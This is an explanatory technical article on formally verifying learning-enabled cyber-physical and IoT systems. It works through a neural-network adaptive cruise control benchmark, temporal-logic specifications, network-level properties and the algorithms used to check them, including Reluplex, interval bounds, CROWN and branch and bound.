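# Formal verification of cyber-physical and IoT systems that contain machine-learning components

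## What are learning-enabled cyber-physical and IoT systems, and what does it mean to verify one?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system satisfies a stated property in every case that a model of the system allows. Chip designers rely on it routinely. For about a decade, researchers have been trying to extend it to machines partly controlled by neural networks, such as cars that brake in response to camera images, drones, aircraft that taxi themselves, and connected devices in homes and power grids. The main difficulty is that a neural network gets its behaviour from data and nobody wrote down what each part of it should do, whereas engineers write ordinary control software line by line to meet a requirement.

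### The systems and their learned parts

A cyber-physical system is one in which software senses and acts on a physical process. *Cyber-Physical Systems and Internet of Things* (Greer, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, credits Helen Gill of the National Science Foundation with coining the term in 2006. "Internet of Things" (IoT) came from networking and information technology, and covers physical devices with sensors or actuators (parts that move or switch something, such as a brake or a valve) that exchange data and commands over a network. The study compared 31 definitions of cyber-physical systems with 30 of the IoT and found the recent ones largely interchangeable. Other writers had tried to separate the two by control, platform, use of the internet or human involvement, but none of these criteria was reliable. Verifying one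 car with one controller still differs in practice from verifying several hundred devices whose messages may arrive late or not at all.

Engineers split such a system into a plant and a controller. The plant is the physical process under control, such as a car on a road, and is described by equations of motion. The controller reads the sensors and computes a command, which the actuators carry out. This changes the plant, and the sensors then measure its new state. The controller and plant together form the closed loop. Because each command affects the next sensor readings, a small error can grow from one step to the next or cancel out, and analyzing the controller alone will not show which.

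A learned component is a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour was trained from data. Much of the literature calls it a "learning-enabled component". The definition in *Assured Autonomy*, a programme page of DARPA, the US military's research agency, also covers components that keep learning while they operate, which are harder to verify than a network whose training has ended.

*Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, describes an emergency braking system, built in a driving simulator, that uses three neural networks. The car approaches an obstacle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away and has to stop between 1 and 3 metres short of it. For perception, an 11-layer network estimates the distance from each camera image. For control, a second network, trained by trial and error with a reward, uses that distance and the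 car's speed to set the brake force 20 times a second. For anomaly detection, a third network compresses each camera image and rebuilds it. It was trained on a limited range of scenes, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, and a run of large errors raises an alarm. The training images contained simulated rain only up to 20 on a scale of 100, so the alarm is useful in a downpour, when the distance estimates are less trustworthy.

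Learned components also do state estimation, working out quantities such as position or speed from noisy and incomplete measurements. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) notes that driving and aircraft collision avoidance increasingly rely on neural networks for sensing, estimation and combining data from several sensors.

### Model, specification and procedure

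Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe the usual form of a verification task in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property. It returns either yes, or no with a counterexample, which is a concrete run in which the system violates the property. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) adds that when the system is a controller, the environment model may be what closes the control loop. The model in a closed-loop proof therefore includes the network, the plant's equations and anything else that can affect them.

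The specification is a precise statement of the property and of the conditions under which it must hold. For a network on its own, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

where f is the network, X the set of inputs under consideration and Y the set of acceptable outputs. Every input in X must give an output in Y. For a closed loop the property usually concerns the plant's state over time, since nobody minds what number a controller emits as long as the car keeps its distance.

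The procedure is an algorithm that tries to settle the question. In practice it returns one of three answers: proved, refuted or unknown.

### A running example: adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car when the vehicle in front gets too close. A small version of it has become a standard test problem in ARCH-COMP, a friendly yearly competition where developers run their verification tools on shared benchmarks. In the version described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the rear car, known as the ego car. Its five inputs are the set speed (30), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed. It outputs a single acceleration command every 0.1 seconds. There is no camera, so the network receives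 the distance as an exact number.

Both cars obey the same equations. Position changes at the rate of the speed v, speed changes at the rate of the acceleration a, and the acceleration follows the command c according to

a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

where the last term is air drag. A car therefore does not take up a new command at once. It covers about 86% of the difference in the first second. The cars start anywhere in these ranges, in metres and seconds:

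| At time 0 | Lead car | Ego car |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |

Then the lead car brakes, with a command of −2. The specification requires the gap to stay at or above 10 + 1.4 × (the ego car's speed) for the next 5 seconds.

The initial gap is smallest when the lead car starts as far back as allowed and the ego car as far forward, which gives 90 − 11 = 79 metres. The required distance is largest at the highest ego speed, where it is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 metres. Every allowed start therefore leaves at least 26.72 metres beyond the required distance.

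According to the equations, the lead car slows to about 23 metres per second in 5 seconds and covers about 139 metres. An ego car that held 30.2 metres per second would cover 151 metres, and the gap would shrink from 79 metres to about 67, which is still enough. But an ego car under a steady command of +2 would end up about 47 metres behind the lead car, when the required gap at its speed would be more than 64 metres. Whether the property holds therefore depends on what the network outputs in each of 50 successive control periods, from every allowed start, and the table of starting ranges does not determine those outputs.

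Simulating the system from a finite number of starting points is not enough to verify it. Four starting quantities vary, so trying ten values of each takes 10,000 runs. Even if every run keeps the distance, the ranges are continuous, so infinitely many starts lie between the ones tried. A run from one start proves nothing about a nearby start without a bound on how far the two runs can diverge. This is a particular concern with neural networks, because slight changes in input can produce badly wrong outputs. Adding such a bound can turn simulation into a proof. Tran and Xiang describe a method that divides the inputs into small cells, runs the network once per cell and bounds the largest deviation inside each cell. The proof depends on this bound, which gets looser as the number of layers grows.

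A problem from the 2026 competition illustrates what sampling can miss. It involves a double pendulum, two jointed rods that a neural network is meant to keep upright, with four starting quantities each between 1.0 and 1.3. Two of the tools that refuted one version of the problem used the same starting point, where all four quantities equal 1.3. Uniform random sampling would almost never pick exactly that point, although it might find other failures nearby.

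For cruise control all four tools entered in 2026 returned a proof, by computing limits on every gap the two cars can reach.

### Sound, complete, and the answer "unknown"

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Liu and colleagues survey several dozen methods for checking neural networks. All of them are sound, but many give up completeness for speed.

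They give it up through over-approximation. The exact set of outputs or states that a system can reach tends to have a complicated shape that takes a lot of computation to find, so the tool computes a simpler, larger set that is certain to contain it. Suppose that in one control period the true gap can be anywhere from 65 to 95 metres, and the requirement is at least 50. A tool that computes a range of 58 to 101 has proved the property for that period, because even the impossible gaps it included are safe. A looser range of 44 to 115 doesn't settle the question, because the tool cannot determine whether the gaps below 50 are real or artefacts of the method. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining what networks do, describes this outcome as a "don't know" state, in which the property may well be true but the bounds are too loose to show it.

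A spacecraft docking problem in the same competition has remained in this state, with no known violation and no proof. A network steers one craft towards another, and the approaching craft's speed must stay under a limit that depends on the distance between them. Two tools reported a result, and the developers of both saw no violation in simulations. In one tool, the computed set of reachable states grew too large over time. The other was too imprecise to finish the proof, though it succeeded once its developers halved the range of starting velocities. The full problem therefore stayed open for another year.

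Refutations also need care, because a simulation solves the plant's equations approximately, and a run that appears to break the rule could be the result of numerical error. The developers of CORA, one of the competing tools, recheck each suspicious run with guaranteed bounds before they count it as a counterexample.

A sound tool's proof applies only to the model it analyzes, and the result can change with the model. Three of the four tools proved that a network swings a single pendulum into its target range in time. The fourth, immrax, cannot represent a controller that updates at intervals, so its developers assumed one that reacts continuously. Under that assumption, the same network fails because a run from the upper corner of the starting set misses the deadline. Both results are correct for their respective models. The cruise control proof is similarly limited. It assumes that the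 lead car brakes in exactly one way, so it does not cover a lead car that brakes harder.

One possible fix is to over-approximate the environment, here the world outside the car, by letting it do anything at all. Seshia and colleagues note that this worked well for device drivers and similar software. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they expect it to produce so many impossible accidents that the results become useless.

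### Why older methods did not carry over, and how the field began

Formal methods had decades of success with circuits and programs before anyone applied them to neural networks for driving. As Seshia and colleagues observe, the thing to verify in those earlier cases was a C program or a circuit description, which engineers could read and simplify. Engineers can also inspect every weight in a network, and each layer does simple arithmetic, but no single weight means anything to a reader, and there are no named variables or branches to reason about. Specifications were also missing, because nobody can define mathematically what makes a set of pixels a pedestrian. And the behaviour comes from the training data, so retraining yields a different system with nothing proved about it. Seshia and colleagues proposed to get round the missing specifications by stating the property for the whole vehicle,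 such as a minimum distance from any object, and leaving the learned component unspecified. The cruise control benchmark takes this approach.

In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) compared conventional and learned-controller versions of eight control systems, including cruise control. The learned versions had on average 25.7% more functional blocks and 20.5% more connections in their design diagrams. Yusuf and Gaaloul argue that established checking methods are often inadequate for the learned versions.

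Tran and Xiang mention early verification work that could handle networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. The field took its current form around 2017 and 2018. Seshia and colleagues had written the first version of their paper in July 2016 for a workshop on safety and control for AI. On 16 August 2017 DARPA (2017) announced the Assured Autonomy programme. It criticised safety standards for assuming that a system stops changing once deployed, and said that showing an autonomous vehicle to be as safe as a human driver by road testing alone would take millions of trials, perhaps over decades. Simulation would reduce the number of trials but, in the agency's view, gave very little confidence about rare and severe events. By October 2018 there was enough work for Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) to review it in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*. They thought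 it unrealistic that anyone would ever verify every part of an autonomous system, and expected more from monitors that watch the system as it runs. The competition category that includes cruise control reached its eighth edition in 2026.

The first phase of DARPA's programme applied these ideas to real machines. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a small test aircraft that taxied using learned perception and stopped when its camera view was obscured, a military vehicle that used a verified learned method to separate ground from obstacles in laser scans, and an undersea vehicle that inspected structures on the seabed. A monitor and a fallback made the aircraft stop, which is useful but is not a proof about the network. The work on the undersea vehicle went further. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026)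 reports that researchers verified both the networks that interpret its sonar and parts of its closed loop, but it still calls the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved issue.

Some vehicles and drones now incorporate large language and vision models, which are far larger than a controller with 100 neurons. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a high benchmark score for such a model does not establish that the vehicle using it behaves correctly. The paper proposes keeping these models out of the trusted core and focusing proofs on the parts and interfaces whose correct behavior can be specified.

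## Which properties can be stated precisely enough to check?

A verifier can check a property only if it is written as a formula over quantities in the model. "Drive safely" doesn't qualify, because safety is not a variable in the equations that describe two cars' motion. Most properties that researchers have formalized concern either a whole system's behavior over time or one network's inputs and outputs. A proof about a formula cannot show whether it captures what people want.

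### Properties of the whole system

A safety property forbids a set of bad states. If X₀ is the set of allowed starts, B the bad set and x(t) the state at time t, then

for every x(0) ∈ X₀ and every t from 0 to T: x(t) ∉ B

The cruise control requirement has this form, with B containing every state in which the gap is too small. Sasaki and colleagues describe another benchmark, a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating arm inside it. From a small range of starting states, all four state variables must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds.

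A car that never leaves the garage satisfies most safety properties, so engineers also ask for progress towards a goal set G:

for every x(0) ∈ X₀ there is a time t ≤ T with x(t) ∈ G

In the same competition, a small wheeled vehicle starts about 10 units from its target and must arrive within 10 seconds, pointing the right way and almost at rest, while a small bounded error disturbs its acceleration. The deadline makes this property easier to refute, because without one a finite run can never show that the vehicle fails, since it might still arrive later. Computer scientists call the version without a deadline a liveness property, and *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes both liveness and safety in its specification language.

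Stability means that a system pushed slightly off its resting point stays close to it and, in the stronger version, returns. In symbols, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

‖x(0)‖ < δ ⇒ ‖x(t)‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0

where the resting point is 0, and the stronger version adds that x(t) → 0. Since no tool can follow runs for ever, the usual approach is to find a function V that is positive everywhere except at the resting point and decreases along every run. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a yearly contest for tools that check networks, which includes such a problem for a simplified drone. The drone's motion in this benchmark is itself a small network, trained to approximate the real equations. A proof therefore covers the approximation, and the error between it and the equations needs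 a separate bound.

### Signal temporal logic

Formulas with times in them soon become hard to read in ordinary mathematics. Signal temporal logic is a compact language for them. It descends from the temporal logic that Amir Pnueli introduced into system design, which described sequences of discrete events and ignored how much time passed between them. Signal temporal logic works with real-valued signals and measured time. In 2010 Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, gave its grammar, in essence, as

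φ ::= f(x) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U_I φ₂

A formula is either an inequality on the current signal values or built from smaller formulas with "not", "and" and "until". The "until" formula φ₁ U_I φ₂ is true if φ₂ holds at some moment in the time interval I and φ₁ holds continuously up to that moment. The most common abbreviations in practice are "eventually", defined as ◇_I φ = true U_I φ, and "always", defined as □_I φ = ¬◇_I ¬φ, which means that φ holds throughout I.

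With d for the gap and v for the ego car's speed, the cruise control requirement becomes

□[0,5] (d − 10 − 1.4v ≥ 0)

Nesting the operators allows a deadline to run from an event instead of from the start. Let "close" mean that the gap is below the required distance. Then □[0,60] (close → ◇[0,3] ¬close) allows the car to get too close during the first minute if it restores the required distance within 3 seconds each time.

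The meaning of "always" depends on whether time is continuous. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses whole-number time steps, so "always" covers only the values at those steps. If a formula requires a gap to always stay above a limit, the gap can dip below the limit between two steps and recover by the next without violating the formula.

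On any single run, the formula is either true or false. This treats a car that misses the required distance by a centimetre like one that misses it by 30 metres. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed replacing the verdict with a number, usually called the robustness of the run and here called its margin, to keep it apart from the robustness of a network. The rules follow the grammar. The margin of f(x) ≥ 0 is the value of f(x), "not" changes the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two margins. "Always" then takes the smallest value over the interval and "eventually" the largest. For cruise control the margin of a run is

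ρ = min over t in [0,5] of (d(t) − 10 − 1.4v(t))

In this invented run, the lead car slows from 29 to 23 metres per second and the ego car reacts a little late.

| Time (s) | Ego speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Required distance (m) | Gap minus required (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| 1 | 30 | 58 | 52 | 6 |
| 2 | 29 | 54.5 | 50.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 27 | 51 | 47.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 25 | 48.5 | 45 | 3.5 |
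| 5 | 24 | 47 | 43.6 | 3.4 |

The margin is 3.2 metres, reached at 3 seconds, although the gap is smallest at 5 seconds. The signals are assumed to be straight lines between rows, so the minimum must fall on a row. If the gap at 3 seconds had been 47 metres, the margin would have been at most −0.8 metres and the formula would have been false.

Donzé and Maler restate a theorem that the verdict stays the same if every inequality's left-hand side changes by less than this margin at every moment. In the invented run, a distance sensor error of up to 3 metres cannot have hidden a violation if the speed is exact. A speed error of 1 metre per second uses up 1.4 metres of the margin.

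The margin is much less informative about timing. If a signal must become positive before a deadline, a run that becomes positive early and stays positive receives the same margin as one that reaches the same peak just before the deadline. Donzé and Maler therefore define a second measure, which is how far the times when an inequality becomes true or false can shift earlier or later without changing the verdict. A run with a time margin of 0.2 seconds against lateness still meets its deadline if those times come 0.1 seconds later.

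The margin is measured for a single run, so to verify the requirement, a tool has to show that the margin is at least zero for every run from every allowed starting state.

### Probability bounds

Sensor noise and starting conditions can often be described by a probability distribution, in which case requiring that a system never violate a property φ may be stricter than necessary. The requirement can instead be P(φ) ≥ p, meaning that a run satisfies φ with probability at least p. *StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues) presents a tool that computes such probabilities for temporal properties, including those of learned cruise control and emergency braking systems.

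The tool in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) represents each reachable set as a linear function of a random vector α, which has a normal distribution cut off by linear inequalities. The paper defines the probability of a set as the probability that α satisfies the set's inequalities. A temporal property adds further inequalities on α. The tool can compute the exact probability that α satisfies them, which takes a lot of computation, or give a lower and an upper bound.

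The result lies between 0 and 1, unlike the margin, which in the cruise control example is a distance in metres. The result depends on the assumed distribution. For control systems, the method needs a linear plant, so it cannot handle the air-drag term in the competition's version of cruise control.

### Properties of a network on its own

The property that researchers check most often on a single network is local robustness: small changes to a given input x₀ must not change the answer. For a classifier,

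‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀))

For a network that outputs a number, the right-hand side becomes |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) checked this property with Marabou, a neural network verification tool, on networks meant to detect failing components on board a satellite.

The same term can mean different things in different fields. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk on certifying networks for aircraft, Cofer (2023) uses "stability" to mean insensitivity to small changes around training points, and "robustness" to mean behaviour near the edge of the conditions the system is designed for. A control engineer would read "the network is stable" as a claim about the plant returning to rest.

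Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, supplied a benchmark that combines three component properties. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, prepared it from records of mechanical bearings wearing out. Three convolutional networks read a window of recent sensor measurements, 400 to 800 numbers in all, and estimate how much useful life a part has left. As Ladner and colleagues describe the specifications, they are:

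- **Robustness.** Between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate may move only within a set range.
- **Monotonicity.** Inputs shift by 5% to 20% in one direction, and the estimate must not move the wrong way. For a reading that grows with wear, x ≤ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≥ f(x′).
- **If-then rules.** When the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range. This is the plain form x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y.

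The robustness and monotonicity checks apply only around points picked at random from a test set, so proving all of them still leaves most of the input space unexamined. The if-then rules cover whole regions, but someone has to know in advance what estimates would be sensible there. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 collaboration between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins, used the bearing-life estimator to show that formal methods can supply evidence for certification. The estimator's output supports maintenance on the ground, where a wrong estimate is less dangerous than in flight, but EASA still concluded that the tools needed to scale better.

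Physical limits are properties that engineers did not have to invent for machine learning, because the equations already existed. The VNN-COMP power-flow benchmark uses networks that predict the solution of a standard grid problem, how to set the generators for a given electrical load. A prediction is only usable if it respects the physics and the equipment, so the benchmark checks four constraints:

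| Constraint | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Power balance | Net power at each junction = sum of flows in the lines connected to it |
| Thermal limits | Flow on each line stays between its minimum and maximum |
| Generation limits | Each generator's active and reactive power stay within its range |
| Voltage limits | Each voltage magnitude stays within its range |

A network that approximates a solution will rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so the property requires the violation of a constraint to stay below a threshold for every load in a range around a known solvable case. The benchmark's designers adjusted the thresholds and load ranges until a simple search no longer found a counterexample easily. This makes the benchmark a good test of verifiers, but a grid operator would want thresholds based on the equipment. The designers also acknowledge that their load changes do not exactly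 match physical laws.

### Neither kind of property implies the other

A cruise control network that outputs +2 for every input is perfectly robust and never violates monotonicity, because changing an input never changes the output. But a steady command of +2 brings the ego car closer to the braking lead car than the requirement allows.

A network can also break a component-level rule while the closed loop stays safe. For example, a network might keep a car at a safe distance for every allowed starting state, but accelerate hard if the gap were ever 5 metres. Although this breaks the sensible rule "brake when the gap is below 10 metres", the closed loop is still safe within its specification because the car never gets that close.

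Work on aircraft collision avoidance illustrates both levels. Cofer reports that Collins engineers used Marabou to check a network developed by Boeing. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it fails to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. This failure is a defect in the network, but whether two aircraft would collide also depends on whether flights reach that state and on what other systems are on board. In a related demonstration, a monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft and could switch from the network's plan to a backup planner's. The team deliberately included a defective network among the test cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when someone connects them to the requirements of the system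 around it.

### Comparing two runs

Local robustness and the Collins version of monotonicity compare every input with one fixed point. The network's output at that point is a known number, so a tool needs to reason about only one unknown input. The global versions quantify over all pairs. Global robustness, for example, requires

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

for every x and x′ in the input set, and neither output is known in advance.

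Information-flow security has the same two-run structure. It requires that two runs with the same public inputs look identical to an outside observer, even if their secret inputs differ:

public(x) = public(x′) ⇒ observed(x) = observed(x′)

A connected heating controller that sends fewer messages when nobody is home can reveal whether the house is occupied, but only to someone who compares traffic from an occupied day with traffic from an empty one. Standard signal temporal logic judges one run at a time, so it cannot express the absence of such a leak. The same formula can also rule out interference: if "public" stands for trusted inputs and "observed" for the brake command, it requires that untrusted messages not affect the brakes. Such interference is a particular concern once many devices share a network.

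### VNN-LIB: writing the property down for a tool

Most network verifiers read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file. The VNN-LIB file lists constraints on the network's inputs and outputs that only a counterexample to the property would satisfy. If the verifier shows that nothing satisfies all of them, it has proved the property.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field concentrated on fast algorithms and treated language support as secondary. VNN-LIB 1.0 supports this claim. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults of version 1.0. That version had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants, and no precise definition of what a file meant mathematically. Users could not state whether the numbers were exact reals or the rounded ones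 a computer uses. It also assumed one network with one input and one output, which excluded global monotonicity and every other property that compares two unknown inputs.

Benchmark designers worked around the limits by changing the network. For a controller that taxis an aircraft, the permitted output depended on the input, so the designers added a connection that copied the inputs to the output. The power-flow designers needed sines and cosines to compute violations, so they attached a second part to the network to calculate them. Others merged several networks into one file. Roy and colleagues point out that the verified file is then no longer the file that runs on the device, and that the tool cannot reuse results from one copy of a network when it checks another.

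Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query, or several copies of the same one. Abridged, a query about whether the cruise control network ever accelerates less when the gap is larger would look like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1,5])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network f-copy (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C float32 [1,5])
  (declare-output D float32 [1,1]))
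(assert (<= A[0,3] C[0,3]))   ; the copy gets the larger gap
(assert (> B[0,0] D[0,0]))    ; and accelerates less
```

The full query would also set the other four inputs equal and keep everything within range. Another keyword, `isomorphic-to`, marks two networks with the same structure but different weights, so a query can compare a network before and after retraining. The new version also covers networks with several inputs or outputs, lets a query constrain values inside the network, and requires users to declare number types. Roy and colleagues formalised the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant that checks definitions by computer.

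Adoption was quick, and every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came in a 2.0 version. Four in the extended track exist only in 2.0, including a monotonicity problem for an aircraft collision avoidance network and a nonlinear cruise control problem. The language supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the sines in the power-flow equations have to stay inside the network. It still has no operators for time, so checking a requirement over 5 seconds of driving requires either a tool that handles the closed loop directly or a translation of the plant into network form.

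| Property | Usual method | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Compute reachable sets and check that they miss the bad set | Every allowed start, up to a time limit |
| Reaching a goal, deadlines | Compute reachable sets and check that they lie inside the goal in time | Every allowed start, by the deadline |
| Stability | Find a function that decreases along every run | All future time, from a stated region |
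| Local robustness | Bound propagation, with branch and bound | Every input near the chosen points only |
| Monotonicity | The same, with two copies of the network for the global version | Every shift from a chosen point, or every pair of inputs |
| Physical limits | Bound the largest violation of each constraint | Every input in a range, up to a tolerance |
| Probability bounds | Pass a distribution through network and plant | A probability, or limits on it, under the assumed distribution |
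| Information-flow security | Compare two copies of the system | Every pair of runs that differ only in the secret |

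## How is a neural network checked on its own?

For a single network, most of these properties have the form x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y. To check one, a tool must either find an input in X whose output lies outside Y or show that no such input exists.

Many tools express the property as a condition on one number. For a classifier, that number could be the score of the correct answer minus the score of a rival, so the property holds if the number is positive for every x in X. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines verification this way, as finding the minimum of a function over X. The exact minimum always settles whether the property holds, but many tools compute only a lower limit on it, which takes much less computation. A positive limit proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

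### Why the cases multiply

A network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum z through an activation function. The usual choice in verification research is the ReLU (rectified linear unit):

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A positive sum passes through unchanged and the neuron is active, while a negative sum becomes 0 and the neuron is inactive. The function is linear in both states, so if every neuron's state were known, the whole network would reduce to one linear function. Linear programming (a standard way to optimize a linear quantity under linear constraints) would then answer the question quickly.

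Verification is difficult because some neurons are active for some inputs and inactive for others. Suppose that over all of X a neuron's sum stays between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. If l < 0 < u, it is undecided and gives two linear cases, so n undecided neurons give up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 undecided neurons, the limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification is still feasible because many of these combinations are contradictory and never occur. However, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

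A network small enough to check by hand shows how the methods differ. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

At most one of the two terms is positive at a time, so y is the absolute value of x and lies between 0 and 1. A verifier is not given this in advance. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 1.5.

### Exact encodings and Reluplex

One approach is to hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula about numbers can be true. It receives the network's equations, the condition that x is in X and the condition that the output is outside Y, with each ReLU written as "if z ≥ 0 then the output is z, else 0". A mixed-integer solver handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with sum z and output r, the constraints are in essence

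r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ M·b, r ≤ z + M·(1 − b)

where b is 0 or 1 and M is a number larger than |z| can ever be. Setting b = 1 forces r = z, and setting b = 0 forces r = 0. The small network needs two such variables and so has four cases. Two of them allow only x = 0, and in the others y = x or y = −x. In no case does y exceed 1.5, so the requirement holds.

General-purpose solvers did poorly on networks of realistic size. Katz and colleagues tested four SMT solvers and the commercial optimizer Gurobi on eight simple problems about two 300-neuron networks, with a limit of four hours. Two of the SMT solvers solved none of the problems, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi solved three within a second but timed out whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex, an algorithm Katz and colleagues designed for such networks, solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

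Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming. Simplex lets variables break their limits temporarily and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex stores each neuron's sum and output as two separate variables and also lets these disagree for a while. Katz and colleagues trace a run on equations that describe the small network above, asking whether any x in [0, 1] gives a y in [0.5, 1]:

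1. All variables start at 0. Since y is too low, the algorithm raises it to 0.5, which forces the first neuron's output up to 0.5.
2. The first neuron's sum is still 0, so it disagrees with the output. The algorithm raises the sum to 0.5.
3. The sum must equal x, so x rises to 0.5. The second neuron's sum becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0.

The algorithm finds a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting into cases. It splits a neuron into active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the limits on every variable as it goes. After it had split about 10% of the neurons, the tighter limits often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. When limits contradict each other, the algorithm can abandon the current branch and sometimes undo several earlier splits at once.

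Much of the same team later built Marabou, the tool used on the satellite and Boeing networks. Newer frameworks still build directly on *Reluplex*, such as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) for convolutional networks, which are often used on images.

### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation replaces every number in the network with a range. It is a simple case of abstract interpretation, a theory of sound approximation that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes the theory's success with ordinary software. Astrée, an analyzer built on the theory, checks aircraft programs of a few million lines for run-time errors and raises very few false alarms.

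The lower limit on a neuron's sum comes from taking the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. The upper limit comes from the opposite choices. In the small network, x and −x both range over [−1, 1], so each ReLU outputs a value in [0, 1], and y lies in [0, 2]. This range is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The method cannot rule this out because it keeps only a range for each neuron, without recording that both neurons depend on the same x. In a deep network, the ranges tend to get looser from layer to layer.

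### Linear relaxation

A better approximation keeps the dependence on the input. Over a range from l to u that includes 0, the graph of the ReLU is a line with one bend. The smallest convex region containing it is a triangle with the sides

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

A linear programming solver can take one triangle per undecided neuron and find the lowest output the triangles allow. This gives fairly tight limits but is slow for large networks. CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps only two lines per neuron, the triangle's upper side and a lower line r ≥ αz with a slope α between 0 and 1. It starts at the output and substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until the limit on the output is a linear function of the network's input. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner, so no solver is needed. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics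 processors (GPUs) do quickly.

For the small network, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so the upper lines are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When they are added, x cancels and y ≤ 1. This proves the requirement and is also the exact maximum.

The lower lines show why the slopes matter. With slope α₁ for the first neuron and α₂ for the second,

y ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x ≥ −|α₁ − α₂|

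With slopes of 1 and 0, this gives only y ≥ −1. With equal slopes it gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so a tool can search for the tightest one. A poor search may make the limit looser, but it will still be valid. α-CROWN searches by gradient ascent, improving all the slopes a little at a time.

### Branch and bound

Sometimes no choice of slopes is good enough. Changing the plus sign in the small network to a minus gives t = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. Suppose the property is that t never exceeds x by more than 0.1. Combining the upper line for the first neuron with a lower line for the second gives

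t − x ≤ (x + 1)/2 + αx − x = 1/2 + (α − 1/2)x

At x = 0 the right-hand side is 0.5 for every α, so no slope can bring the limit below 0.5. Even the full triangles allow t to exceed x by 0.5 there, although the true excess is zero.

Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem. If x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x and the second outputs at least 0, so t − x ≤ 0. If x < 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs at least −x, so again t − x ≤ 0, which completes the proof. In the original network with the plus sign, the same split gives y = x when x ≥ 0 and y = −x when x < 0, which is the exact function rather than just its range.

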